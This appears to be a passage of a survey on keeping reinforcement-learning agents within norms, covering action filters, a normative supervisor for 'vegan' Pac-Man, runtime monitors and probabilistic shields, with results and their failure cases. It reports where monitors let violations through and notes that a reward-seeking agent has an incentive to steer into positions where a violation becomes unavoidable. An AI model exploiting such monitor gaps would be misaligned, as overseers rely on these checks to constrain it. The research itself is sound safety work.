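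The agent had to reach the shopping baskets. Its state was its position on a grid of 19 by 23 squares, 437 in total. The demonstrations were 1,000 trips by a Q-learning agent that had trained for 2,500 episodes, losing 50 points for each violation. After excluding the squares that the agent could not enter and those where it had reached its goal, 349 squares remained. The learner found an obligatory action for 278 of them, or 80%, which left no choice of action in those squares.

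With this filter, a new agent completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, and Scheutz and Little report no violations. An agent without the filter took about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. On the full shopping task, where the norms also cover things like shoplifting and blocking the exit, an ordinary Q-learning agent committed more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

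The comparison makes the filter look somewhat better than it is, because the demonstrator had learned from penalties and so committed its violations before the new agent began. Most of the 278 "obligations" are probably steps on a good route to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action may look obligatory only because it is the best one, and that an unobserved action may be inefficient rather than forbidden. An agent with this filter therefore complies by copying the demonstrator, and may have to avoid many actions that no norm forbids.

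The method also assumes that every action has a fixed result. If a shopper can slip or get pushed, the agent may land on a square that no demonstrator visited. Every action there counts as forbidden, so the filter blocks them all. Scheutz and Little suggest that the agent could try actions until it gets back to a familiar square, which means switching the filter off.

### When no action is left

Rules written by hand can also leave an agent with no permitted action. For example, a one-way street where stopping is forbidden might have a new no-entry sign at the far end. A car that reaches the sign can drive on, reverse or stop, and a different rule forbids each of these. All three rules are action-local, and the car complied with all of them until it reached the sign.

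Obligations cause deadlock more easily than prohibitions because an obligation rules out every action but one. A driver at a red light has to stop, but if another rule requires moving forward to let an ambulance through, the two rules leave the driver no permitted action.

If the filter forbids every action, the software may not report the problem. The formula for masked probabilities then divides by zero. If the programmer instead gives every forbidden action the same huge negative score, the softmax assigns them equal probabilities and the agent picks one at random.

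A designer can prevent some deadlocks by ranking the rules. Kalweit and colleagues' lane-change test included the German rule that drivers must keep right when there is room. The safety rule took priority when the two conflicted. Staying in lane always counted as safe, so the agent always had a permitted action. If the ranking means that the lower rule doesn't apply in such conflicts, the agent has complied with both rules. Otherwise it has only chosen the lesser violation, as Neufeld's normative supervisor does.

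Another solution is to give the agent an action that no rule ever forbids, such as waiting. Boutilier and colleagues assume that such an action is always available. The assumption is realistic for a program that chooses advertisements, but not for a car in a no-stopping zone.

Without a ranking or a safe default, the agent has to avoid reaching the deadlock. In one of Han and colleagues' puzzles, the agent must place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The current board is enough to check whether each placement is legal. On a 4-by-4 board, a first queen in the corner is legal, but the agent can then place at most two of the three remaining queens. To reject the corner, a checker has to consider later moves.

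Let D be the set of states in which F forbids every action. An agent that must never violate F must also never enter D, and "do not enter D" is an outcome-dependent norm. So even a set of purely action-local norms can require prediction.

A designer can check for this problem without knowing the dynamics, by confirming that every state has at least one allowed action. If D is empty, the filter can work without predictions, but otherwise somebody has to know which actions lead to D. Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it could lead to also has a safe action, and so on until the end of the episode. An agent that starts in a state with a safe action and takes only safe actions will therefore always have another one. In the one-way street example, this test would reject the turn into the street, provided the checker's model includes the new sign.

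Agents can also learn to avoid deadlocks by trial and error. Han and colleagues' agents earned the full point on every board from 4 by 4 to 10 by 10, which suggests that they had learned to avoid bad openings. An agent that runs out of moves in a puzzle only loses the game, but a car learning this way would have to get stuck in the street before it learned to avoid deadlocks. To handle conflicts between norms in an uncertain environment, Schmitt (2025) adds a planner to Q-learning so that the agent can work out the consequences before it moves.

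## Writing an outcome norm as a rule about the next move

A designer who knows how an environment works can sometimes rewrite an outcome-dependent norm as a list of forbidden moves that a simple filter can apply, as in the flower-bed example.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tried this on "vegan" Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. The maze has 20 by 11 cells and 97 food pellets, and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point per move. The game normally ends if a ghost catches Pac-Man, but when he eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts, so the norm can lower the agent's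 score by 800 points, more than the 500 it earns for clearing the maze.

### Eating a ghost, in terms of moves

Pac-Man's moves are North, South, East, West and Stop. None of them is "eat", so Neufeld and colleagues wrote counts-as rules. Going North counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and could end up in the cell Pac-Man is about to enter. Ghosts move at most one cell per turn, so the rule checks whether the ghost is now in that cell or directly above, below, left or right of it. The other four moves have similar rules.

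Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, written (2,3), with no walls nearby. The table shows how far Pac-Man would be from a scared ghost after each move, if the ghost is now either two cells or one cell to the north.

| Move | Pac-Man's next cell | Distance to a ghost at (2,5) | Distance to a ghost at (2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2,4) | 1, forbidden | 0, forbidden |
| Stop | (2,3) | 2 | 1, forbidden |
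| South | (2,2) | 3 | 2 |
| East | (3,3) | 3 | 2 |
| West | (1,3) | 3 | 2 |

The ghost at (2,5) may well move in another direction, and then going North would be harmless. Neufeld and colleagues treat any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as if it did, and call this a "cautious" model of action. Their five rules are a compact way of writing F_P, the set of forbidden pairs that a designer can derive from a next-step norm and the dynamics P.

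The supervisor doesn't need a model to apply these rules, but the rules contain facts about the dynamics, such as how fast ghosts move. If a programmer made the ghosts twice as fast, the filter would let dangerous moves through, and somebody would have to rewrite the rules.

In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) translated the same norm by hand into a different logical language. They worked out that Pac-Man can eat a ghost on the next move only if the ghost is one or two cells away. This leaves three relative positions: next to Pac-Man, two cells away in a straight line, or diagonal. They forbade the risky moves in each position.

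Hatschka and colleagues found that even a simple obligation can require many rules when written in this form. They also mention a norm that would be much harder to translate, "See to it that the child stays dry." The agent must not pour water on the child, and may also have to keep the child indoors because it is about to rain. The list of forbidden moves would therefore have to include opening the door when it looks like rain.

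### What the supervisor does at each move

Before each move, the game program passes the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the moves the walls allow. The supervisor turns this into logical facts and adds the counts-as rules that matter in the current position. A theorem prover then derives which moves to delete from the list before the policy chooses one. The prover rarely handled more than 50 rules and took about a thousandth of a second on average.

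If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the "lesser evil". It takes each move in turn, assumes that the move is obligatory, and counts the rules that then apply and the rules that this assumption defeats:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The supervisor passes on the move with the highest score. If several moves tie, the policy chooses among them.

Neufeld and colleagues describe one such case from their records. One scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man, and another was just around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could go West, go East or stop. Going West might take him into the second ghost as it rounded the corner, going East would take him into the first ghost, and stopping would let the first ghost reach him. The distance test rules out each move because of exactly one ghost, so all three moves get the same score.

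However, East is certain to end in a violation, while West and Stop end in one only if a ghost moves a certain way. The score can't reflect this difference because it counts rules without accounting for probabilities. The policy breaks the tie, and a policy that has learned to earn points from ghosts may well choose East.

Neufeld and colleagues then added a rule for unavoidable violations: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. With this rule, the supervisor recommended only Stop. They added the rule to show that their logic can handle obligations that arise from a violation, but in this position the rule also excluded the worst move.

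### The results over 1,000 games

The experiments used two policies, each trained on 250 games. The "hungry" policy learned to chase scared ghosts. The "safe" policy learned to avoid both scared and ordinary ghosts, because its training method did not distinguish between them. Each row of the table covers 1,000 test games.

| Policy | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
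|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | off | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | on | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Safe | off | 90.5% | 1,208.1 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | on | 91.4% | 1,216.7 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

With the supervisor on, the hungry agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740. It still won almost as often, unlike the agent in the small maze, which played very badly with a filter alone. Its average score fell by about 400 points, about 340 of them from the ghosts it no longer ate. The rules that Hatschka and colleagues wrote gave a similar result of about 31 ghosts in 1,000 games (13 blue and 18 orange), and the difference from 43 is small enough to be due to chance.

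The supervisor generates a report whenever it finds no compliant move, so Neufeld and colleagues could see what caused the remaining violations. In nearly all of them, Pac-Man was in a passage with a scared ghost closing in from each side. The one exception in 2,000 games occurred in a dead end with a ghost at the exit.

Neufeld and colleagues also proved that no other deadlocks are possible under the vegan norm. Two ghosts cannot block every exit from a cell that has three or more. A deadlock therefore requires a cell with one or two exits, and ghosts close enough to make stopping dangerous as well.

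How often Pac-Man gets trapped depends on the policy, which the supervisor cannot influence until Pac-Man is already trapped. The safe agent ate half as many ghosts as the hungry one under the same rules. In another test, the norm lapsed after the first violation, so Pac-Man could then eat any ghost for the rest of the game. The hungry agent violated the norm in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts.

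Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the extra reward drew the agent into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The rise in violations is small enough to be due to chance, but an agent that keeps the points it earns in such positions has an incentive to seek them out. A filter that checks only the next move does not stop it from doing so.

### Danger zones

For "vegetarian" Pac-Man, only the blue ghost is off limits, so the two ghosts can no longer trap Pac-Man between them. Even so, the agent ate one blue ghost in a trial of 100 games. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same time, as had also happened in the small maze. The range rules did not cover a ghost that becomes scared during the move.

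In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues explain that reports from the early trials helped identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They labelled these places "danger" and forbade Pac-Man to enter one while a ghost was nearby. Entering a dead end harms nobody, so writing this rule required predicting further ahead than writing the range rules did. A person again made the prediction, this time after seeing what had gone wrong.

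With the danger rules, the agent ate no blue ghosts in 100 games, but this is weak evidence that the rules helped because it had eaten only one without them. In the later runs of 1,000 games, a better-trained agent had a recorded average of 0.00 blue ghosts both with and without the rules. Playing well may already keep an agent out of some of the danger. For example, one of the dead ends contains no food, so a good player has no reason to go there. The agent won about 90% of its games with or without the rules, so they did not noticeably hurt its play.

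Marking a few places would not work for the vegan norm, because almost any passage can become a trap when there are two ghosts to avoid. Neufeld and colleagues instead tried to keep the ghosts from becoming scared. The "cautious" version barred Pac-Man from the cells with power pellets. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, with an average score of 28. The "over-cautious" version barred it from blocks of 3 by 4 cells around the power pellets. These blocks contained food that Pac-Man needed to win, so it lost every game.

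A player can win without eating power pellets, so the cautious version didn't have to do so badly. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons why it did. The forbidden cells created four more dead ends, where ordinary ghosts could corner Pac-Man and end the game. The policy also had no information about the ban, so it kept ranking the move onto the power pellet highest. The supervisor removed that move every time, and the next best was sometimes Stop, so Pac-Man stood in front of the pellet until the ghosts moved away or caught him. Training with the filter in the learning rule should help with the second problem.

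Neufeld and colleagues conclude that designers cannot always write rules that keep an agent out of such positions, and that a mechanism for planning ahead would be desirable. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) likewise criticize the supervisor for not accounting for violations by later actions.

### When one step is enough

Call a state compliant if it is not one of the forbidden states B. A filter that looks one step ahead is enough if, from every compliant state, at least one action leads only to compliant states:

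for every s not in B, there is an action a such that P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for all s′ in B

In any compliant state, the filter allows at least one action, and every action it allows leads to another compliant state. An agent that starts in a compliant state and follows the filter therefore stays compliant for as long as it runs. Applying the filter requires knowing only which next states are possible, not how likely they are.

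Vegan Pac-Man fails the condition in the maze's corridors. When Pac-Man stands between two scared ghosts, the state is compliant because it has not eaten either one, but no move is sure to lead to another compliant state. The condition holds at junctions with three or more exits, so the supervisor never ran out of moves there.

The condition only needs to hold in the states the agent can reach with the filter on. A designer can therefore sometimes repair a failure by making the bad states unreachable. The danger rule for dead ends is an attempt to do this.

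In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study this kind of filter in general. Their "guard" is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states it permits. They prove that if a norm prohibiting particular states is enforceable at all, a guard with an explicit list of prohibited next states can enforce it by looking one step ahead.

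One of their examples shows what the list must include. From s0, a system can go to s1, then s2, then s3, where it violates the norm. It can also go to s4 and then s5, where it stays without violating the norm. If the guard prohibits only s3, the system can reach s2, where the only next move is prohibited. The guard therefore has to prohibit the move from s0 to s1, even though s1 itself does not violate the norm. The guard checks only the next move when it runs, but whoever writes the list must first follow the branch through s1 to its end.

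Without such a list, the guard may have to do much of the lookahead itself. Alechina and colleagues show that for some norms written in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states, the guard can need to look ahead as far as the length of the longest path through the system that never repeats a state.

### When stopping is the safe move

The easiest way to meet the one-step condition is to give the agent an action that is always available and never leads to a forbidden state. For a computer program, that action is often to halt.

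In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied monitors that can only halt a program. Such a monitor observes each step the program is about to take and halts the program if that step would break a rule. It has no information about what the program might do later. Schneider proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are norms requiring that some bad thing never happen. An execution that violates a safety property does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

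"Do not send messages after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor has to record whether the program has read a file, but it doesn't have to predict anything. "A customer who pays will be served" is not a safety property, because the customer could still be served after any wait. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation, and halting the program would guarantee that the customer is never served.

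"Do not eat ghosts" and "do not enter the private road" are both safety properties, but this does not guarantee that a simple monitor can enforce them. Schneider's theorem establishes that monitors can enforce only safety properties, and Schneider gives an example of a safety property they cannot enforce, a norm that no user may be denied a resource for more than a certain number of seconds. If the monitor halts the program, time keeps passing and the violation happens anyway. If the norm counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting works because no further steps occur.

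Like the clock, the ghosts in Pac-Man keep going when the monitor stops Pac-Man, so a scared ghost in the next cell can still move into him and be eaten. A monitor that could freeze the whole game would enforce the vegan norm perfectly. No monitor has that much control in the physical world, where stopping a car on a level crossing, for example, does not stop the train.

The supervisor can substitute another move instead of halting. Schneider considered this much the same as halting, but other researchers later proved that monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce some norms that are not safety properties. This extra power doesn't help Pac-Man in a trap, because the rules forbid every substitute move too.

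A monitor can also enforce a norm by enforcing a stricter one. Schneider warns that this may rule out acceptable behaviour. In the extreme case, the stricter norm rules out everything, as nearly happened with over-cautious Pac-Man.

### The lane again

The delivery car example shows that a one-step rule can fail to prevent any violations. A designer following the Pac-Man method would write that driving on counts as entering the private road if the car's next position could be on the private road. This rule forbids nothing until L2, where it forbids the car's only move. The supervisor then has to choose the least bad move available, and since there is only one, it returns that move. The car drives on, and one trip in ten through the lane ends on the private road, the same rate as without a supervisor.

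Letting the car reverse at L2 doesn't help much, because the lane is one-way and reversing breaks a traffic rule. If each move conflicts with one rule, the two moves tie on score, even though reversing is certain to violate a rule and driving on has only a one in ten chance of doing so. The policy then chooses between them. Neufeld attributes such avoidable deadlocks to the separation between the supervisor and the policy, which planned its route without taking the norms into account.

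Suppose instead that the car can stop at L2 and a parked car there bothers nobody. This case meets the one-step condition, and a monitor that halts the car will keep it off the private road. But the car cannot see the gate from L2, so the monitor has to halt it on every trip, including the nine in ten when the gate is open. The car complies with the norm but never delivers anything by that route. If the lane is a fire route where nobody may park, stopping is also a violation.

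The rule that works, "do not take the lane at J", is the equivalent of a danger zone. It adds a single pair to F, and the car takes the detour from its first trip. To write it, the designer had to follow the lane for three moves and know that the gate is sometimes shut, which leaves only the private road. That is easy for one lane. In a town with thousands of junctions, where gate hours change, nobody could keep F up to date by hand, but a program could compute it from the map and the transition probabilities.

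## Computing consequences when the environment is known

A program that has the map and the transition probabilities can find the dangerous moves by working backwards from the forbidden states. It first finds the moves that could lead directly to a forbidden state, then the moves that could lead to a position where such a move is unavoidable, and so on for as many steps as the norm covers.

### The recursion

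Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching B within k steps that the agent can achieve from state s. Three rules define it:

- Vₖ(s) = 1 if s is in B
- V₀(s) = 0 if s is not in B
- otherwise, Vₖ(s) = the minimum, over all actions a, of pₖ(s, a)

Here pₖ(s, a) is the violation probability of an action, which is the expected value of the state it leads to:

pₖ(s, a) = sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

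Each row of the table shows one round of this calculation for the delivery car and uses the results of the row above. Reaching the goal ends the trip, so the goal's value is always 0.

| Steps ahead (k) | L2, drive on | L1, drive on | J, take the lane | J, take the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The value of driving on at L2 is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Driving on at L1 leads to L2, so its value is L2's value from the previous round. In the third round the risk reaches J.

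Q-learning also passes information back along the lane, one position per trip. The recursion needs no trips because it takes the 0.1 from the model instead of sampling the gate.

With a horizon of two steps, the lane looks harmless at J. The risk becomes visible at L1, where the car no longer has a choice. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a robot that looks two squares ahead. The robot avoids a nearby vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat further away.

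If the norm has no time limit, the program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. In the lane this takes three rounds, but in a large environment the values may rise slowly for a long time. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that stopping early gives only a lower bound on the risk. After two rounds, for instance, the lane still has a value of 0. They therefore use an algorithm that also computes an upper bound, and build their filter from that bound so that any remaining error makes the filter too strict rather than too lax.

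### From values to a table of allowed moves

A filter that uses these values is called a shield. If the norm allows no risk, the shield removes every action with a violation probability above 0. At J, it removes the lane and leaves the detour. At L1 and L2, it would leave no actions, but a car that starts at J with this shield never reaches them.

None of this depends on the car's experience, so a program can do the computation before the first trip and store whether each action is allowed in each state. For example, the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every state-action pair from the model, then gives the agent a list of allowed actions at every step of training. While the agent is running, the shield only looks up an entry, so a longer horizon doesn't slow it down.

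The finished table is a set of forbidden pairs (s, a), so the same filter could apply both the table and the rule about one-way streets. A norm about actions specifies these pairs directly, but the program has to compute them for a norm about outcomes. If the town removes the gate, the program has to recompute the entry for the lane, while the ban on the private road stays the same.

A model-free agent with this shield can therefore comply with an outcome-dependent norm without ever acquiring a model. Whoever computed the table needed one.

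As with the Pac-Man filter, the agent should train with the shield on. Penalties alone are not a substitute, since in the experiments in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), penalties of up to 1,000 per violation made unshielded agents safer but did not guarantee compliance.

### What the agent will do later

The minimum in the recursion assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next state onwards. This has made no difference so far, because the car has no choices after J. Suppose now that the car can also wait at L2 for a tow truck, which will take it to the goal by a public road, but never does.

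Under the assumption of the best later behaviour, L2 now has a value of 0, and so does the lane at J. To use the car's actual behaviour instead, the program replaces the minimum with an average over the agent's policy π:

V(s) = sum over all a of π(a | s) × p(s, a)

Since the car always drives on, this gives 0.1 for both L2 and the lane.

The right number depends on what controls the car at L2. If the shield is still running there, it removes "drive on", so the car has to wait, even though its own policy never waits there, and the lane is free of risk. If somebody checks only the choice at J and the car follows its own policy afterwards, the risk is 0.1.

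Using the actual policy means that the values change during training as the agent learns. Goodall and Belardinelli accept this drawback and use a learned model to estimate the risk under the agent's current policy. A backup policy takes over when the risk is too high.

A very cautious designer could assume the worst later behaviour by replacing the minimum with a maximum. If the car starts at a depot one move before J, leaving would then have a violation probability of 0.1, because the car might go on to take the lane. A shield that allows no risk would never let the car leave. This makes little sense if the same shield will remove the option of taking the lane one move later.

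### Demanding certainty

If the norm allows no risk, the agent needs to know only which transitions are possible. The computation then becomes a *safety game*. The agent chooses an action, and an opponent representing the environment chooses any state that the action could lead to. The agent loses if the game ever reaches B.

The *winning region* W contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. To find it, a program

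- starts with all states outside B;
- deletes every state in which each action could lead out of the set;
- repeats the deletion until no such state is left.

In the delivery example, the program deletes L2 and then L1, but keeps J because of the detour. In each state of W, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible results all lie in W. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives the time this takes as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

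Within W, the one-step condition that vegan Pac-Man failed in the corridors always holds, because the deletion removes those traps and every position from which the ghosts could force Pac-Man into one.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the *most permissive shield* as the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state. When the norm requires certainty, there is always exactly one, because safe shields can be merged. If two shields each allow only actions that keep the agent in W, so does a shield that allows every action either of them allows. Merging all the safe shields gives the most permissive one, which never blocks an agent that would have complied without it.

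*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which brought shields to reinforcement learning, builds the game from a small state machine for the norm and a simplified model of the environment. The game in its worked example has 602 states, and the agent can stay safe starting from most of them.

The drawback of demanding certainty is that it treats the environment as a malicious opponent, which most environments aren't. The car would have to avoid a lane whose gate is shut even one time in a million. In vegan Pac-Man, the shield would treat ghosts that wander at random as if they were hunting Pac-Man. If two hunting ghosts can always corner him eventually, W contains no state with scared ghosts, and the shield has to keep him away from the power pellets, as the "cautious" rules did.

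*Easy-to-Use Shielding* includes a game in which an adversary chases the agent. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent could concentrate on its task. The unshielded agent did not learn to get away, and the adversary kept catching it throughout training.

### Setting a threshold

A *probabilistic shield* allows an action if the probability that it leads to a violation is low enough. In another test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding*, an agent crosses a slippery floor with lava on it, and the shield allows a risk of either 1% or 0.1%. This threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents, while an unshielded agent kept slipping into the lava.

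Thresholds can be absolute or relative. Cano Córdoba states both in terms of the probability of avoiding B, which is 1 minus the violation probability. With an absolute threshold of 0.6, the shield allows an action if it leaves the agent at least a 60% chance of avoiding B. With a relative threshold of 0.6, the action must preserve at least 60% of the best chance available in that state. If the best action has a 75% chance of avoiding B, the shield allows any action with at least a 45% chance.

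An absolute threshold is stricter when the situation is already bad, but it can rule out every action. With a threshold of 0.95, a car at L2 without the option to wait has no permitted action, because driving on has only a 0.9 chance of avoiding the private road. Cano Córdoba recommends falling back on the safest action in such states, which a relative threshold always allows.

### How risk adds up

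Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the risk of a whole run to the same figure. If an agent takes a 1% risk at each of 100 independent decisions, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep the total at 1%, the limit for each decision would have to be about 0.01%. This works only if the designer knows how many decisions there will be, and it gives the same small allowance to decisions that carry no risk and to those where a little risk would be useful.

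Cano Córdoba shows that a shield can allow every action an agent takes and still fail to keep it out of B. Suppose the agent can leave a state by a nearly safe exit or try an action that leads to B one time in ten and otherwise returns it to the same state. Trying once and then leaving preserves 90% of the best chance of avoiding B, so a shield with a relative threshold of 0.9 allows the attempt. The shield allows it again each time the agent returns to that state, so an agent that never takes the exit will end up in B with probability 1.

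The root of the problem is the assumption about later behaviour. At each decision the shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, and at the next decision it lets the agent do something else. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, have an example with three points in a row. At the first two, the agent can choose a safe move or a risky one that ends in B with probability 0.1. At the third, it has only a risky move. Taking the risk at the first point and playing safe at the second gives

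0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The risky move at the second point also has a value of 0.19. A shield with a limit of 0.2 per decision therefore allows both moves, and an agent that takes both reaches B with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by storing a risk allowance q along with the state. At the start, q is the limit for the whole run. Before each move, the agent divides its allowance among the states that could come next, subject to two conditions:

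- sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′) ≤ q
- q(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every s′

The first condition stops the agent from exceeding its current risk allowance. The second is needed because even the safest behaviour cannot reduce the risk in s′ below V(s′). A state in B always needs an allowance of 1.

Suppose the limit for the three points is 0.2 and the agent takes the risky move at the first. Then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q(s′) can be at most 0.2, so the agent's allowance at the second point is at most 0.111. The risky move there requires 0.19, so the shield removes it. If the agent had made the safe move at the first point, it would still have the full 0.2 and could take the risky move at the second.

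Whether an action is permitted in a given state now depends on what the agent did before. In the terms used for history-dependent norms, the allowance is the memory state m. A limit per run therefore compiles into a rule about triples (s, m, a), whereas a limit per decision needs only a table of pairs (s, a).

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent with this shield stays within the limit both during and after training. With exact values of V, the best policy under the shield also earns as much as any policy that respects the limit. They tested the method on tasks that included a Pac-Man game with one ghost to avoid and a limit of 1% for an episode of up to 1,000 moves. The agent stayed within the limit in every task, but it learned more slowly where the safe route was much longer than the direct one.

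### No single best shield

If compliance must be certain, a designer can always use the most permissive shield. Heck and colleagues prove that this is not always possible when the limit on the probability of violation is strictly between 0 and 1. In their example, adapted here to the car, a coin toss decides which of two junctions the car reaches. At each junction, one road always ends on private land and the other never does. The norm allows a violation probability of 0.5.

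A car that would take the bad road at only one of the two junctions, northern or southern, complies with the norm, but a car that would take it at both violates the norm. Suppose a car arrives at the northern junction and chooses the bad road. The shield has no record of what the car would have done at the southern junction. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with a car that may be compliant. If it allows the move, it has to block the bad road at the southern junction, and so it interferes with a compliant car that would take the bad road only there.

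The designer therefore has to decide what the shield should assume about the agent's behaviour in the branches that did not happen. An *optimistic* shield assumes the safest behaviour there. It never blocks a compliant agent, but in this example it allows the bad road at both junctions. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst behaviour and allows the bad road at neither junction. Intermediate shields allow it at only one junction and cannot be loosened further without breaking the limit. A designer who picks one of these also decides at which junction the agent may take the risk, which the norm does not specify.

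This is consistent with the result about allowances, where the agent has to divide its allowance before the coin lands, for instance by assigning all of it to the north, so the shield has the missing information.

Heck and colleagues also build an online shield step by step, starting with only the safest actions allowed. After each run, the shield adds choices the agent proposed, as long as the probability of a violation stays within the limit for every agent that might use the shield. The table gives two of their results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell shows the violation probability, then the share of actions the shield allowed.

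| Shield | Power management, limit 0.01 | Drone delivery, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.912 |
| Certainty | 0 (77%) | 0 (16%) |
| Limit per decision | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.139 (92%) |
| Online shield | 0.010 (79%) | 0.197 (73%) |

In the power management task, the limit per decision had no effect. In the drone task it worked well and allowed more than the online shield did, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The certainty shield blocked most of the actions the drone attempted. A designer who can accept some risk gains a lot from the online shield in the drone task but very little in the power management task.

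### Large environments and uncertain probabilities

The drone model has about 87,000 states, and computing the minimum risk for every state took less than a second. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of moving objects. In the vegan Pac-Man maze, which has at most 220 cells, Pac-Man and two ghosts can be arranged in up to 220³ (about 10.6 million) ways. Tracking which of the 97 food pellets are left would multiply this by 2⁹⁷.

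The food doesn't affect whether Pac-Man eats a ghost, so the shield's model can leave it out. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left the coins out of the model for their Pac-Man game, which still had more than 100,000 states. The agent can still learn in the full game. A designer who wants only the shield needs a correct model of the part of the environment that affects compliance with the norm, but doesn't need to model the rewards.

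That part does have to be correct. If the designer believes that the gate is shut 5% of the time and the norm allows 8%, the shield lets the car into the lane, where the true risk is 10%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each probability with a range. For every action, the recursion uses the least favourable probabilities in the range, and then takes the minimum over actions as before:

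V(s) = minimum over a of (maximum over P in the range of (sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)))

If the gate is shut between 5% and 20% of the time, the lane gets a value of 0.2. The shield then keeps the car out of the lane under any limit below 20%, including limits such as 15% that the lane would in fact satisfy.

In the experiments, the ranges came from 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. When samples were few, shields that used a single estimate of each probability often missed the required safety level. Shields that used ranges met it. Their rewards were lower at first, but their results came close to those for a known model as the number of samples increased. In one version of Pac-Man, however, the ranges from very few samples were so wide that no shield could guarantee the required level.

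## Looking ahead with a simulator or a learned model

In most large environments, nobody can write down all the transition probabilities, and a table covering every state would be too big to compute. A shield can avoid both problems by looking ahead from the agent's current state while the agent is running. It tries actions in a simulator, follows each one for a few steps and blocks those that lead to a forbidden state, without having to consider states far from the current one.

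A simulator is also a model, but it gives less information than a table of transition probabilities because each run produces only one result. In a simulator of the delivery car's town, the gate would be open on about nine runs in ten, so a shield that simulated the lane ten times would find the gate open every time, and miss the risk, about 35% of the time.

### Safety rules for Atari games

Some video games have an exact simulator in the form of an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console and can save a position, try a move and go back. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses one to study Atari 2600 games. A game's state is little more than 128 bytes of memory, but working out what the bytes mean is hard.

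They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Each property defines a set B of forbidden states. Some properties are general, such as not losing a life, and others belong to one game, such as not stepping out of bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk. A program recognized the forbidden states from the number of lives, the score or the colours of particular pixels.

The study tested seven agents trained with five model-free methods. Each agent played from 30 starting positions and satisfied a property only if it reached no unsafe state in any run. The games were deterministic apart from the starting position, so the 30 runs covered everything that could happen in this set-up.

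Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed. Twenty-four of the 43 properties were violated by every agent, and only 4 had no violations. An agent must satisfy 3 of those 4 to reach even a tenth of a human player's score. Agents with higher rewards tended to have more safe runs (correlation 0.69).

These agents are now old, and the figures can't be used to judge current ones. The likely explanation is that an agent trained only for a high average score learns to respect a norm only as far as the score depends on it, which would also apply to newer agents trained this way.

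### Searching five steps ahead

Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield that checks each move in the emulator before the agent makes it:

- The shield saves the present position and plays on for H steps with the actions the agent prefers. If no unsafe state turns up, the agent makes its move.
- Otherwise, the shield goes back to the saved position and searches other paths of H steps.
- The agent takes the action it ranks highest among those that begin at least one safe path. If there is no safe path, it makes its original move.

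Because the emulator is deterministic, this is the recursion for the lowest violation probability with every transition probability equal to 0 or 1. The shield does not guarantee safety at step H + 1, so an agent can follow a safe path into a position where it can no longer avoid a violation.

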